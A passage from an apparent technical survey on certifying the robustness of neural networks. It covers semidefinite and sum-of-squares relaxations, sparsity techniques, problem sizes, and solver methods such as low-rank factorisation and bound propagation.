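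Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio also multiply pairs of inequalities in *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations*. If a neuron's output a is nonnegative and a value x in the previous layer is at most u, then a(u − x) ≥ 0, which caps the entry P[ax] at uP[a]. Two adjacent hidden layers of 100 neurons have 49,800 inequalities of this kind, so Lan and colleagues add only some of them, starting with the pairs that have the largest weights, and stop once the bound is high enough to prove the property.

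Lan and colleagues' method raised the share of certified cases on networks that classify handwritten digits from 35% to 70% with about 1,000 neurons, and from 0% to 82% with about 10,000. The doubly nonnegative program already implies the products this method uses if it includes the neurons' limits, each with a slack variable and a squared equation. The method therefore gets part of that program's benefit with fewer constraints.

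One can also choose cuts based on the SDP's solution. *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) solves the SDP, adds linear inequalities that exclude the false optimum, and solves again. The gap shrinks to zero as the rounds increase. Lan and colleagues doubt that this will scale, because every round requires solving the full SDP.

The redundant products described earlier serve the same purpose in binary networks. Yang and colleagues found that these products made level-one bounds up to 55% more accurate than bounds from linear relaxations. Their method was on average 4.5 times faster than exact integer programming for box perturbations and 11.4 times faster for Euclidean balls.

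### The single-neuron barrier

Linear relaxations take much less computation than SDPs, so they would be preferable if they could be made equally tight. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) put the existing linear verifiers into one framework in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. The best possible method in this framework applies the triangle relaxation to each neuron. They computed this optimum for a range of image classifiers, using more than 22 CPU-years, but it hardly narrowed the gap between the robustness that fast verifiers could prove and the upper bound found by attacks. Researchers call this limit the single-neuron barrier.

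For example, a network can compute the maximum of two numbers between 0 and 1 as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), whose largest value is 1. The triangle relaxation uses only the range of x₁ − x₂ to replace the ReLU with the upper bound (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, which gives a bound of 1.5. Level one gives (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.21. The convex hull of all points (x₁, x₂, ReLU(x₁ − x₂)) gives exactly 1. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) uses this kind of hull to tighten linear verifiers, relaxing each neuron jointly with all its inputs instead of with their weighted sum.

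Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, studied relaxations that treat many neurons together. Their strongest layerwise relaxation takes the convex hull of each layer's entire graph, regardless of the computation required, but it can still give loose bounds. In their example, the first layer maps a square of inputs to a set that contains the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 on that set and 0 at the midpoint. Every convex set that contains the two points also contains the midpoint, so the relaxation cannot prove any lower bound above 0. Scaling up the output weights can make the error arbitrarily large.

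Plain level one fails on the same example. Averaging the two runs that reach (2, 0) and (0, 2), with every later neuron set to zero, gives a mixture that satisfies all the level-one constraints and has an objective of 0. Triangle cuts do not exclude this mixture, but the doubly nonnegative condition does. For the neuron ReLU(u₁ − 1), the negative part b equals 1 − u₁ when the output is zero, so b is −1 in the first run and 1 in the second. The product bu₁ is therefore −2 in the first run and 0 in the second. Its average is −1, which violates the condition that this average be nonnegative.

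The barrier remains even when hulls span several layers. For any fraction of the depth below 100%, Mao and colleagues construct networks on which hulls spanning that fraction of the layers have arbitrarily large error. They separate the two parts of the earlier example with layers that pass their input through unchanged. A hull over the full depth is always exact, but computing it amounts to solving the original problem. These theorems have formal proofs in Lean.

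Mao and colleagues also give two ways to make the layerwise relaxation exact. The first appends neurons that clip the output to its true range, which leaves the function unchanged on the allowed inputs. This requires knowing the exact bounds already, so it can't be used to compute them. But it proves that every continuous piecewise linear function can be represented by a network for which the relaxation gives exact bounds. Single-neuron relaxations lack this property. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) found that the triangle relaxation doesn't give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the maximum of two numbers. Training networks specifically for multi-neuron relaxations might therefore make them easier to certify, but Mao and colleagues leave that to future work.

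The second way is to split the inputs into convex pieces whose images remain convex polytopes in every layer. The relaxation is then exact on each piece. Branch and bound, a standard method, creates pieces by picking an undecided neuron and treating its positive and negative inputs separately. It may have to continue until no neuron is undecided if it uses single-neuron relaxations, but it can stop earlier with the layerwise hull. The hull therefore needs no more pieces in the worst case, and exponentially fewer in one example. The number of pieces can still grow exponentially with the number of undecided neurons, and each hull takes much longer to compute than a set of triangles.

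A compromise is to compute joint bounds for only a few neurons. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) selects the neurons with the rules that branch and bound uses to decide where to split. On digit classifiers, this helped the verifier Marabou solve 49% more queries and reduced its running time by 17%.

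## Counting the size of the semidefinite program and reducing it

Extra cuts or a higher level of the hierarchy can close a relaxation gap, but only if the resulting SDP fits in memory. Two binomial coefficients give its size, so we can calculate it before writing any code.

### Rows, moments and memory

With n variables at level k, the main matrix has C(n + k, k) rows, one for each monomial of degree up to k, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Products of two such monomials have degree up to 2k, so there are C(n + 2k, 2k) moment variables. The search for a certificate has the same number of equations, one for each monomial's coefficient. Each inequality also adds a matrix for its multiplier. For a linear or quadratic inequality, this matrix has C(n + k − 1, k − 1) rows, so it is a single number at level one and has n + 1 rows at level two.

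| Variables | Level | Matrix rows | Moment variables | Memory for one matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 101 | 5,151 | 82 kB |
| 100 | 2 | 5,151 | 4.6 million | 0.21 GB |
| 100 | 3 | 176,851 | 1.7 billion | 250 GB |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 | 501,501 | 8 MB |
| 1,000 | 2 | 501,501 | 42 billion | 2 TB |
| 65,000 | 1 | 65,001 | 2.1 billion | 34 GB |
| 65,000 | 2 | 2.1 billion | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 36 million TB |

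The memory column is calculated at eight bytes per entry of the full matrix. Storing only half of the symmetric matrix halves these figures, but a solver works with several matrices of this size at once.

The number of equations often becomes a problem before the size of the matrix does. Wang, Magron and colleagues (2020), in *CS-TSSOS*, put the limit for a standard laptop at matrices with about 5,000 rows and about 20,000 equations. That allows about 200 variables at level one and 24 at level two. At level two, 24 variables give a matrix with only 325 rows but 20,475 equations. The usual solvers, which use interior-point methods, build a second matrix with one row per equation. This second matrix takes 3.2 GB of memory for 20,000 equations, and would take about 170 TB for 100 variables at level two.

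Level one can be easier to solve than this count suggests. Each product of two variables has only one place in the symmetric matrix, so a solver can treat the matrix as the unknown and needs equations only for the network's constraints, a few per neuron. At level two, the same monomial can appear in several places. For example, x₁x₂x₃ is both x₁ times x₂x₃ and x₂ times x₁x₃, so those two entries must be equal. With 100 variables, such conditions add 8.7 million equations.

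### One block for each pair of layers

Correlative sparsity exploits the fact that many pairs of variables never occur together. Draw a graph with one vertex per variable, and join two variables if they share a term of the objective or a constraint. The graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more vertices has a chord, an edge between two vertices that are not neighbours on the cycle. In that case, any positive semidefinite matrix with zeros for all unjoined pairs is a sum of positive semidefinite matrices, each confined to one maximal clique (a clique that is not part of a larger one). A small example is

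x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂² + 2x₂x₃ + x₃² = (x₁ + x₂)² + (x₂ + x₃)².

The left side has no term that multiplies x₁ by x₃, so the cliques are {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃}, and two 2×2 matrices replace one 3×3 matrix.

In the moment form, each clique has its own moment matrix. *Global optimization of low-rank polynomials* (2025) points out that this form needs extra equations to make the moments of shared variables agree between cliques.

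If the graph has a cycle without a chord, matrices that agree on their overlaps may still not come from any joint distribution. Take four variables whose squares all average 1. Suppose that x₁x₂, x₂x₃ and x₃x₄ also average 1, while x₄x₁ averages −1. The first three averages force all four variables to be equal, and the last forces x₄ = −x₁, so no distribution has these moments. Each of the four pairs is possible by itself, however, so checking a separate matrix for each pair does not detect the contradiction. Adding the edge between x₁ and x₃ produces the cliques {x₁, x₂, x₃} and {x₁, x₃, x₄}. The first clique's matrix requires x₁x₃ to average 1 and the second's requires −1, so the two matrices cannot agree on their overlap.

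The running intersection property rules out such cases. It requires an ordering J₁, …, Jₚ of the cliques in which the variables that each clique shares with all earlier ones lie inside a single earlier clique:

Jᵢ₊₁ ∩ (J₁ ∪ … ∪ Jᵢ) ⊆ Jₛ for some s ≤ i.

The four pairs above fail the running intersection property because the last pair shares x₁ with one earlier pair and x₄ with another. The maximal cliques of a chordal graph can always be ordered to satisfy this property, so the usual approach is to add edges until the graph is chordal. Lasserre proved in 2006 that the sparse bounds converge to the true minimum if the property holds and each clique's constraints satisfy the Archimedean condition.

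In a fully connected network, the constraints on a neuron involve its own output and every output of the previous layer. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification*, show that the maximal cliques are therefore pairs of adjacent layers. Consider a network with 1,000 inputs and ten hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, which has 11,000 variables:

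| | One matrix | Ten blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Rows at level one | 11,001 | 2,001 each |
| Memory at level one | 0.97 GB | 0.32 GB in total |
| Moment variables at level one | 60.5 million | 15.5 million |
| Rows at level two | 60.5 million | 2.0 million each |
| Memory at level two | 29,000 TB | 320 TB in total |

Factorising a matrix takes work proportional to the cube of its number of rows, so at level one the blocks reduce that work about 17-fold but reduce memory by only two thirds. Each extra layer adds a block of the same size, whereas doubling the width doubles the rows of every block, which multiplies the memory by four and the factorisation work by eight. Correlative sparsity therefore helps much more with deep networks than with wide ones.

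Neurons that always output zero on the allowed inputs can be left out. If this removes 600 neurons from every hidden layer, a block for two hidden layers has 801 rows instead of 2,001. Neurons that always pass their input through are harder to remove. Replacing such a neuron by its weighted sum makes the layer after it depend directly on the layer before it, which merges blocks.

At level one, splitting the matrix into blocks does not weaken the bound. If the graph is chordal and the blocks are positive semidefinite and agree on their overlaps, one can always fill in the missing entries to get a full positive semidefinite matrix. The network's constraints use only entries inside the blocks, so the full matrix is feasible for the original SDP and has the same objective value.

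The sparse program omits constraints between distant layers. Newton and Papachristodoulou leave out the slope constraints of Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, which can link any two neurons, because these constraints would destroy the block structure. The inequalities of the doubly nonnegative program would destroy it too. From level two upwards, the sparse bound can also be weaker because the program omits products of variables from different cliques.

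Newton and Papachristodoulou tested their method on networks with random weights, including one with two inputs and eight layers of eight ReLU neurons. A full level-two matrix for that network's 66 variables would have 2,278 rows, whereas the largest clique has 16 variables and needs only 153 rows. With multipliers of degree two, the bounds on the outputs were close to optimal. Constant multipliers took less time but gave bounds only as accurate as those from DeepSDP, the program of Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas. This fits the argument that splitting the level-one program into blocks makes it smaller without tightening its bounds.

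Few trained networks have layers as small as eight neurons. Wang and colleagues solved problems with up to about 6,000 variables on a laptop, but they report that correlative sparsity had succeeded on problems with small cliques, with fewer than 10 variables for rounding errors in computer arithmetic and fewer than 20 for power grids. Two layers of 1,000 neurons form a clique at least 100 times larger than these.

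Splitting the matrix also makes it harder to recover a worst-case input from the solution. *Global Extendability of Local Atoms in Sparse Moment Relaxations* (2026) describes Lasserre's sufficient condition for recovery, which requires flatness in every clique and rank-one moment matrices on the overlaps. Later results allow higher ranks under further conditions. When these conditions fail, the blocks may describe partial runs of the network that do not combine into one run.

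### What the sparse hierarchy guarantees

Korda, Magron and Rios-Zertuche proved a rate for sparse Schmüdgen certificates on the hypercube. If the cliques have the running intersection property and the largest contains ω variables, the error at level k is at most of order

k^(−2/(ω+3)).

The total number of variables affects the constant but not the exponent.

| Largest clique ω | Factor in level that halves the bound on the error |
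|---|---|
| 2 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 2,900 |
| 200 | 4 × 10³⁰ |
| 2,000 | 3 × 10³⁰¹ |

With ω = 2,000, raising the level k from one to one million reduces k^(−2/(ω+3)) by only 1.4%. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for the ten-layer network.

Like the dense rates, this rate is an upper bound on the error, not a prediction, and later proofs may improve it as they did the dense ones. The exponent comes from the method of proof. A positive polynomial p that is a sum of terms on different cliques may have terms that are negative in places. The proof first rewrites p as a sum of polynomials, each nonnegative on its own clique, by moving functions of the shared variables from one clique to another. These functions can have kinks, and approximating them closely enough takes polynomials whose degree grows like 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error. The proof then applies a kernel argument to each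 clique, which gives a degree bound that includes this degree raised to the power ω + 2.

Taveira Blomenhofer and colleagues list the sparse rates next to their new dense ones, but their table of lower bounds has no entry specific to sparse hierarchies. They also give the corresponding rate for Putinar certificates with general constraints, k^(−18/(55ω+238)), which requires the Łojasiewicz exponent to be 1 in every clique. A ReLU neuron that can switch sign has exponent 2, so the proved rate for networks is even slower.

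*Convergence rates for sums-of-squares hierarchies with correlative sparsity* compares the sparse hierarchy's guarantee with the dense one's for the same computing time, using the best dense rate known at the time, 1/k². As the required error goes to zero, the sparse guarantee is better if n > ω(ω + 3). For ω = 2,000, that means more than 4 million variables, or about 4,000 layers of 1,000 neurons. Repeating the calculation with the new dense rate of 1/k⁴ doubles the threshold. At the levels people can run, the reduction in rows and equations is a much better reason to use sparsity than these asymptotic results.

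### Term sparsity and symmetry

The graph in *TSSOS* (2019) has monomials as its vertices instead of variables. Two monomials are joined if their product occurs in the problem or is itself the square of a monomial, such as x₁²x₂². Monomials in separate components of the graph then go into separate blocks. Wang and colleagues apply this step inside each clique of variables. One of their examples is

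f = 1 + x₁⁴ + … + x₆⁴ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₃x₄x₅ + x₃x₄x₆ + x₃x₅x₆ + x₄x₅x₆.

The full level-two matrix has 28 rows. The cliques {x₁, x₂, x₃} and {x₃, x₄, x₅, x₆} reduce it to blocks of 10 and 15 rows. In the first clique, the constant 1 is joined to the three squares, x₁ only to x₂x₃, x₂ only to x₁x₃, and x₃ only to x₁x₂. The block of 10 therefore splits into blocks of 4, 2, 2 and 2 rows. The block of 15 splits into blocks of 5 and 10 rows.

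Products within a block can create new monomials, which may require new edges, so the method repeats the procedure until nothing changes. It can't treat the cliques separately, because a new monomial in one clique may involve only variables shared with another clique. If the method ignores such monomials, it may no longer be guaranteed to converge.

One can choose how many edges to add at each step. Joining all monomials within each component gives larger blocks, but after finitely many steps the bound equals the ordinary bound at that level. Adding only enough edges to make the graph chordal gives smaller blocks and possibly a weaker bound. Even the first step may leave large blocks, so *Refined TSSOS* (2024) uses integer programming to shrink the largest one.

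A fully connected network has little term sparsity at level one. Its ReLU equations multiply each neuron by every neuron in the previous layer, and their linear terms usually connect the neurons to the constant 1. The graph then has a single component, so connecting every pair of nodes in it gives the full matrix again. A sparser chordal extension gives roughly the same blocks as grouping the neurons by pairs of layers. Term sparsity can remove more at higher levels, where many of the listed products appear in no constraint.

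Symmetry reduction, where it applies, loses no accuracy. If permuting some variables or changing their signs leaves the objective and the set of constraints unchanged, then averaging a certificate over all these changes gives another certificate with the same bound. The solver therefore needs to search only symmetric certificates, whose matrices split into blocks. Parrilo's polynomial F from the introduction, for example, has only terms of degree four, so it stays the same when x and y both change sign. The six monomials of degree up to two then split into two blocks, one with x and y and the other with 1, x², xy and y². Splitting a large matrix into two equal blocks cuts the factorisation work by a factor of four.

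Wang and colleagues call the assumptions behind symmetry reduction quite strong, and trained networks rarely meet them. Swapping two hidden neurons changes the constraints unless their incoming and outgoing weights match. Some architectures have a built-in symmetry, such as giving the same answer for an image and its mirror image. But a local robustness property usually breaks this symmetry, because the allowed inputs surround one particular image, which is seldom symmetric.

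### Replacing the semidefinite condition

Ahmadi and Majumdar (2017), in *DSOS and SDSOS Optimization*, keep the full list of monomials and replace the semidefinite condition with a stricter one that is easier to handle. They wrote that SOS programs of degree four or six without special structure were limited to about a dozen variables.

A symmetric matrix is diagonally dominant if every diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Such a matrix is positive semidefinite, and the condition can be written as linear inequalities, so we can search for one with a linear program. A polynomial is DSOS if it has a diagonally dominant Gram matrix. Equivalently, it is a sum, with nonnegative weights, of terms m² and (m ± m′)², where m and m′ are monomials.

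A matrix Q is scaled diagonally dominant if DQD is diagonally dominant for some diagonal matrix D with positive entries. Equivalently, Q is a sum of positive semidefinite matrices, each with all its nonzero entries in two rows and the same two columns. The corresponding SDSOS polynomials are sums of squares of polynomials with at most two terms. Finding one means solving a second-order cone program, which is between a linear program and a semidefinite program in difficulty.

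Every DSOS or SDSOS polynomial is SOS, so the certificates are valid. The loss comes from squares with many terms. The polynomial

(x₁ + … + xₙ)² + t(x₁² + … + xₙ²)

is SOS for every t ≥ 0, but it is DSOS or SDSOS only if t ≥ n − 2. With 1,000 variables, t must be at least 998. A neuron in a wide layer adds up hundreds of inputs, so certificates for such layers are likely to need long squares.

SDSOS still gives the exact bound in the earlier example of n ReLUs on the unit ball, because the certificate uses only the squares (aᵢ − xᵢ)² and (aᵢ − 1/√n)², which have two terms each. But each neuron in that example has only one input.

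Ahmadi and Majumdar recover some accuracy by first multiplying the polynomial by a power of x₁² + … + xₙ². For the three-variable Motzkin polynomial, the second power is enough for a linear program to find a proof with eleven squares. Wang and colleagues report that linear and second-order cone relaxations generally give less accurate bounds than SDPs. On continuous problems, these relaxations are also not guaranteed to become exact at a finite level, even for convex quadratic problems.

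The replacement has to be made on the certificate side. Requiring the moment matrix to be diagonally dominant would exclude some genuine runs of the network, so the result might not be a valid bound. As *A Survey of Recent Scalability Improvements for Semidefinite Programming* (2019) explains, the moment matrix should instead lie in the dual cone, which is larger than the semidefinite cone. For SDSOS, this means that every submatrix formed from two rows and the same two columns must be positive semidefinite. The resulting program is easier to solve but still large, because a block of 2,001 rows has 2.0 million such submatrices.

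### Predicting the monomials

Pelleriti and colleagues presented their transformer for choosing monomials at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026 and reported speed-ups of over 100 times. They trained it on more than 100 million polynomials. To generate each one, they picked a short list of monomials, written as a vector z, and a positive semidefinite matrix Q, then multiplied out zᵀQz. The list served as the correct answer for that polynomial. The standard model has six encoder and six decoder layers. It reads a polynomial's coefficients and exponents and outputs the list one monomial at a time.

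An incomplete list makes the SDP infeasible even if the polynomial is SOS, so the algorithm has three safeguards:

1. It checks that every monomial of the polynomial is a product of two monomials in the list, and adds more monomials until this holds.
2. If the SDP still fails, it runs the transformer again with the variables in different orders, ranks the remaining candidates by how often they appear, and tries longer lists.
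3. As a last resort it uses all the monomials that the Newton polytope allows, which is the geometric rule that restricted the Motzkin squares.

A wrong guess therefore takes extra time but cannot lead to a false proof or cause an existing one to be missed. If each list is longer than the previous one by a fixed factor, the total work is at most a constant times that of solving the SDP for the first sufficient list. The safeguards matter most for dense and low-rank matrices Q. Without them, the transformer succeeded on 85% to 95% of sparse and block-diagonal cases but failed on up to 100% of the most complex dense and low-rank ones.

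The largest tests compared the method with three existing programs:

| Polynomial | Learned list | Fastest other program |
|---|---|---|
| 6 variables, degree 20 | 5.6 s | 87 s |
| 8 variables, degree 20 | 1.5 s | 2,675 s |
| 6 variables, degree 40 | 43 s | None finished |
| 100 variables, degree 10 | 18 s | None finished |

The number of variables can be a poor guide to the size of these SDPs. A full list for 100 variables and degree 10 has 97 million monomials, but Pelleriti and colleagues built these polynomials from lists of about 20. Only part of the speed-up comes from shorter lists. In one group of dense polynomials with eight variables, the learned list had 38 monomials on average, compared with 32 for the list from the Newton polytope. The method was still 91 times faster, mainly because computing the polytope takes so long.

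The transformer cannot speed up a proof that a polynomial is not SOS, because such a proof requires the full list. On these polynomials, the failed attempts multiplied the total time by 2.2 for the smallest problems and by 1.05 for the largest.

Applying this to network certificates would need further work, because the transformer takes one fixed polynomial as input. A Putinar certificate also has unknown multipliers, so the polynomial that must be SOS isn't known in advance. At level one, the transformer would have little to predict, since the list of monomials contains only the constant and the variables. At level two, a block for two layers of 1,000 neurons has 2.0 million monomials, so a short list, if one exists, would save far more.

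## Computing bounds on networks of increasing size

At level one there are no monomials to choose, so any further saving has to come from the way a solver searches for multipliers. It doesn't need to find the best ones, because any multipliers with the right signs give a valid bound. Let v be the vector of the constant 1 and all the network's variables. Multiplying the constraints by their multipliers and collecting terms gives an identity

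score margin = γ + vᵀSv + terms that are nonnegative on every real run,

where the number γ and the symmetric matrix S depend on the multipliers. If S is positive semidefinite, the margin is at least γ. If its smallest eigenvalue is −δ, then vᵀSv is at least −δ‖v‖². On a bounded input set ‖v‖² never exceeds some number R², so the margin is still at least γ − δR².

Methods for larger networks search for the multipliers less thoroughly, or allow fewer of them, which usually makes the bound looser.

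### Interior-point methods

An interior-point solver keeps its matrix strictly inside the semidefinite cone and moves towards the optimum in Newton steps. The result is accurate to many digits, but each step takes a lot of time and memory. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, report that n neurons require order n⁶ time and order n⁴ memory, or about 10 petabytes of memory for 10,000 neurons. Those figures fit an SDP with about as many constraints as matrix entries. A network's SDP has nearly that many constraints only if it includes many product cuts, which multiply pairs of inequalities.

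Splitting the matrix into one block for each pair of layers greatly reduces solving time. In *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026) timed the solver MOSEK on a digit classifier with nine layers of 200 neurons. One image took 48,817 seconds (more than 13 hours) with a single matrix, and 906 seconds with layer blocks and the triangle cuts.

These times cover nine SDPs per image, one for each rival class. Boyer and colleagues replace them with a single SDP. They give each rival class j a variable βⱼ that must be 0 or 1, require the βⱼ to add up to 1, and minimise

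(score of the correct class) − Σ βⱼ · (score of class j).

At the minimum, β selects the incorrect class with the highest score. The relaxation keeps the equation βⱼ² = βⱼ and puts the products of β with the last hidden layer into the last matrix block.

They also remove neurons that always pass their input through. To keep this from merging the blocks, they replace each product between distant layers with linear upper and lower bounds. This loosens the ReLU constraints but shrinks the matrices, and it cut the time for separate SDPs with product cuts by more than half.

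| Network | One SDP for all classes | Separate SDPs | Separate SDPs with product cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 9 layers of 100 | 25 of 96 certified, 5,896 s | 41 of 96, 559 s | 41 of 96, 3,699 s |
| Digits, 9 layers of 200 | 71 of 100, 5,054 s | 56 of 100, 906 s | 56 of 100, 12,184 s |
| CIFAR-100 images | 121 of 139, 2,091 s | 72,136 s for one image | 92,776 s for one image |

With ten classes, the single SDP was slower than separate SDPs with layer blocks, and on the smaller network it also certified fewer images. Its better result on the 200-neuron network may come from extra cuts, since it included 60% of the available product cuts and the separate SDPs included at most 10%. Its clear advantage is that it scales better with the number of classes. On a merged dataset with up to 67 classes, its running time stayed stable, while that of separate SDPs with product cuts rose steeply.

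The CIFAR-100 result is a modest robustness guarantee. The network classified only 139 of 1,000 images correctly, and each pixel could change by at most 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level.

### Low-rank factorisation

*Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (Chiu and Zhang, 2022) reduces the number of unknowns by writing the moment matrix as P = UUᵀ, where U has r columns. Samuel Burer and Renato Monteiro introduced this factorisation in 2003. Any matrix of this form is positive semidefinite, so the solver no longer has to enforce that condition. For a network with 784 inputs and 200 neurons, P has 485,605 distinct entries, whereas U has 9,850 when r = 10.

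The factored problem is not convex, so a solver may stop at a local minimum that is not global. The objective there can be higher than the true minimum of the SDP, and even higher than the network's true margin. When r = 1, the factored problem is the original search for a misclassified input, so a positive local minimum means only that this attack failed, and other inputs may still be misclassified.

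A factored solution therefore needs a separate optimality check, which uses the multipliers that the solver returns along with U:

1. Solve the factored problem with r columns.
2. Build S from the multipliers and compute its smallest eigenvalue, −δ.
3. If δ is close to zero, return the bound γ − δR².
4. Otherwise, add a column to U. The eigenvector for −δ gives a direction in which the objective falls, so the solver can start from there.

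The bound in step 3 is valid even if the solver has not found the global minimum. To show that the bound is tight, Chiu and Zhang need the multipliers to be unique, which follows from the linear independence constraint qualification (LICQ). The ReLU constraints violate LICQ at every point that corresponds to an actual run of the network. However, the factored problem gives each neuron r − 1 extra coordinates, and Chiu and Zhang prove that LICQ holds if every neuron's input has a nonzero value and nonzero extra coordinates. In theory, the number of columns r may have to be of order √n, which would remove much of the benefit of factoring. In their experiments, at most ten columns were needed to reduce the remaining gap to about 10⁻⁸.

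The tests used digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and allowed perturbations up to a fixed Euclidean length. The table shows the number of images certified out of 1,000. The attack ceiling is the number of images for which an attack found no misclassification, so no valid method can certify more. Adversarial training means training on attacked images.

| Network and radius | Attack ceiling | Low-rank SDP | α,β-CROWN | Best triangle relaxation |
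|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, 1.0 | 774 | 762 | 672 | 209 |
| Adversarially trained, 1.5 | 471 | 411 | 248 | 11 |
| Normally trained, 0.7 | 485 | 381 | 124 | 37 |

The low-rank SDP took 47 to 156 seconds per image in these three cases on a laptop. α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound, had a limit of 300 seconds. The SDP clearly passes the single-neuron barrier of Salman and colleagues, shown in the last column.

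*(DNN)²* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) applies the same factorisation, with two columns, to the tighter doubly nonnegative program, which also requires every entry of UUᵀ to be nonnegative. Many of these constraints are active at once, so the multipliers are no longer unique. The solver may return multipliers that give S a negative eigenvalue even when U is globally optimal.

Zhang and colleagues therefore search for the multipliers consistent with U that maximize the smallest eigenvalue of S. If this maximum is at least zero, U is optimal. If it is negative and the program meets a regularity condition such as strict feasibility, U is not optimal.

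On 100 random networks with two inputs and ten hidden neurons, the factored program matched the exact answer in 95% of cases. On wider and deeper networks, it reached the optimum of the doubly nonnegative program in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the network's shape. The check never confirmed a wrong solution, though it occasionally failed to confirm a right one because the search ran out of time.

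The factored solve also scales better than an interior-point method. On toy networks with all weights equal to 1, MOSEK ran out of memory at 143 units, counting inputs and outputs, while the time for the factored solve grew roughly linearly. However, that time excludes the search for multipliers, which is an SDP as large as the original program. Zhang and colleagues solved it with an interior-point method, so (DNN)² cannot yet certify networks too large for such methods. Any multipliers that make S positive semidefinite would work, so a faster search that stops early may be possible.

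### First-order methods on the dual

Dathathri and colleagues work only with the multipliers and never store P or S. They first compute limits for every neuron by bound propagation and rescale all N variables to lie between −1 and 1, so that ‖v‖² is at most N + 1. They then maximise γ − (N + 1)δ over multipliers with the right signs. The penalty (N + 1)δ replaces the semidefinite condition, so an ordinary gradient method can handle the problem.

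Each step needs an eigenvector for the smallest eigenvalue of S. The Lanczos algorithm finds one approximately by multiplying S by a series of vectors. S consists of the network's layers and simple operations on neighbouring layers, so each product takes about as much work as a few passes through the network. The eigenvector shows how to change the multipliers to raise the bound. Any multiplier that must be nonnegative is set to zero if the change makes it negative.

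Lanczos may overestimate the smallest eigenvalue, so Dathathri and colleagues compute it again with a full decomposition before reporting a bound. This took five minutes on a large convolutional network, compared with 0.2 seconds for a Lanczos step. The search needs memory proportional to the number of neurons, but the final decomposition needs the whole matrix, which takes about 3.2 GB for 20,000 neurons.

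They tested networks with no training aimed at making verification easier:

| Network | Neurons | Linear program | First-order SDP | Attack ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, CNN-A-Adv | 10,000 | 0.4% | 87.8% | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 10,000 | 5.8% | 39.6% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 20,000 | 2.2% | 32.8% | 64.0% |

The percentages are verified accuracy when each pixel can change by up to 0.1 for the digits and up to 2/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A convolutional instance took up to about three hours on one graphics processor (GPU).

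The method also works for properties that are quadratic in the output. For a generative network with about 10,000 neurons, Dathathri and colleagues proved a limit on the reconstruction error for perturbations roughly 50 times as large as interval arithmetic could handle.

The method could in principle run on much larger networks, but Dathathri and colleagues found that its bounds loosen as networks grow. The gap to the attack ceiling is 13 points for CNN-A-Mix and 31 for CNN-B-Adv, and it widened further in their preliminary tests on larger networks. On small networks the bounds were only slightly worse than an interior-point solver's, which suggests that the relaxation causes most of the gap. Interior-point solvers cannot handle the large networks, so they cannot be used to check this there.

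### Bound propagation

Bound propagation doesn't use a matrix of products. To bound c·ReLU(z) from below, it replaces each ReLU with a straight line. The line is below the ReLU if the neuron's coefficient is positive, such as αz with α between 0 and 1, and is the upper edge of the triangle, u(z − l)/(u − l), if the coefficient is negative. This gives a linear bound g·z + h. Substituting z = Wx + b turns the bound into a linear function of the previous layer's outputs x, with coefficients Wᵀg, and the procedure repeats until it reaches the network's input. If the final coefficients are c₀ and the inputs form a ball of radius ρ around x̂, the smallest value of the linear part is c₀·x̂ − ρ‖c₀‖.

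CROWN chooses the lines by a fixed rule, while α-CROWN improves the slopes α by gradient steps. The same backward pass gives the limits l and u on each neuron. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example of why the backward pass produces tighter bounds than interval arithmetic. If x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, then y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂ each lie between −2 and 2, so interval arithmetic puts y₁ + y₂ between −4 and 4. The backward pass simplifies y₁ + y₂ to 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2.

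If the bound is too low, β-CROWN uses branch and bound. It adds a multiplier for each split to the same backward pass, so a GPU can process thousands of cases at once.

For box-shaped input sets, this approach is about as tight as any method that treats neurons separately. For Euclidean balls it is looser, as in the earlier example of n ReLUs, because its lines must also hold in the corners of the box around the ball.

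### One extra parameter per layer

SDP-CROWN, from the earlier example of two neurons on a disc, keeps the slopes from bound propagation and tightens the constant h. Chiu and colleagues derived the new constant by writing one ReLU layer as a level-one SDP and solving its dual for every variable except λ, the multiplier of the ball constraint. A direct calculation gives the same formula.

Suppose that ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ρ, and let λ be any positive number. We want a constant h such that c·ReLU(x) ≥ g·x + h. Since ρ² − ‖x − x̂‖² is nonnegative on the ball,

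c·ReLU(x) − g·x ≥ c·ReLU(x) − g·x − (λ/2)(ρ² − ‖x − x̂‖²).

The right-hand side is a sum of separate terms, one for each neuron, plus the constant −(λ/2)(ρ² − ‖x̂‖²). For t ≥ 0, neuron i contributes

- (cᵢ − gᵢ − λx̂ᵢ)t + (λ/2)t² if xᵢ = t,
- (gᵢ + λx̂ᵢ)t + (λ/2)t² if xᵢ = −t.

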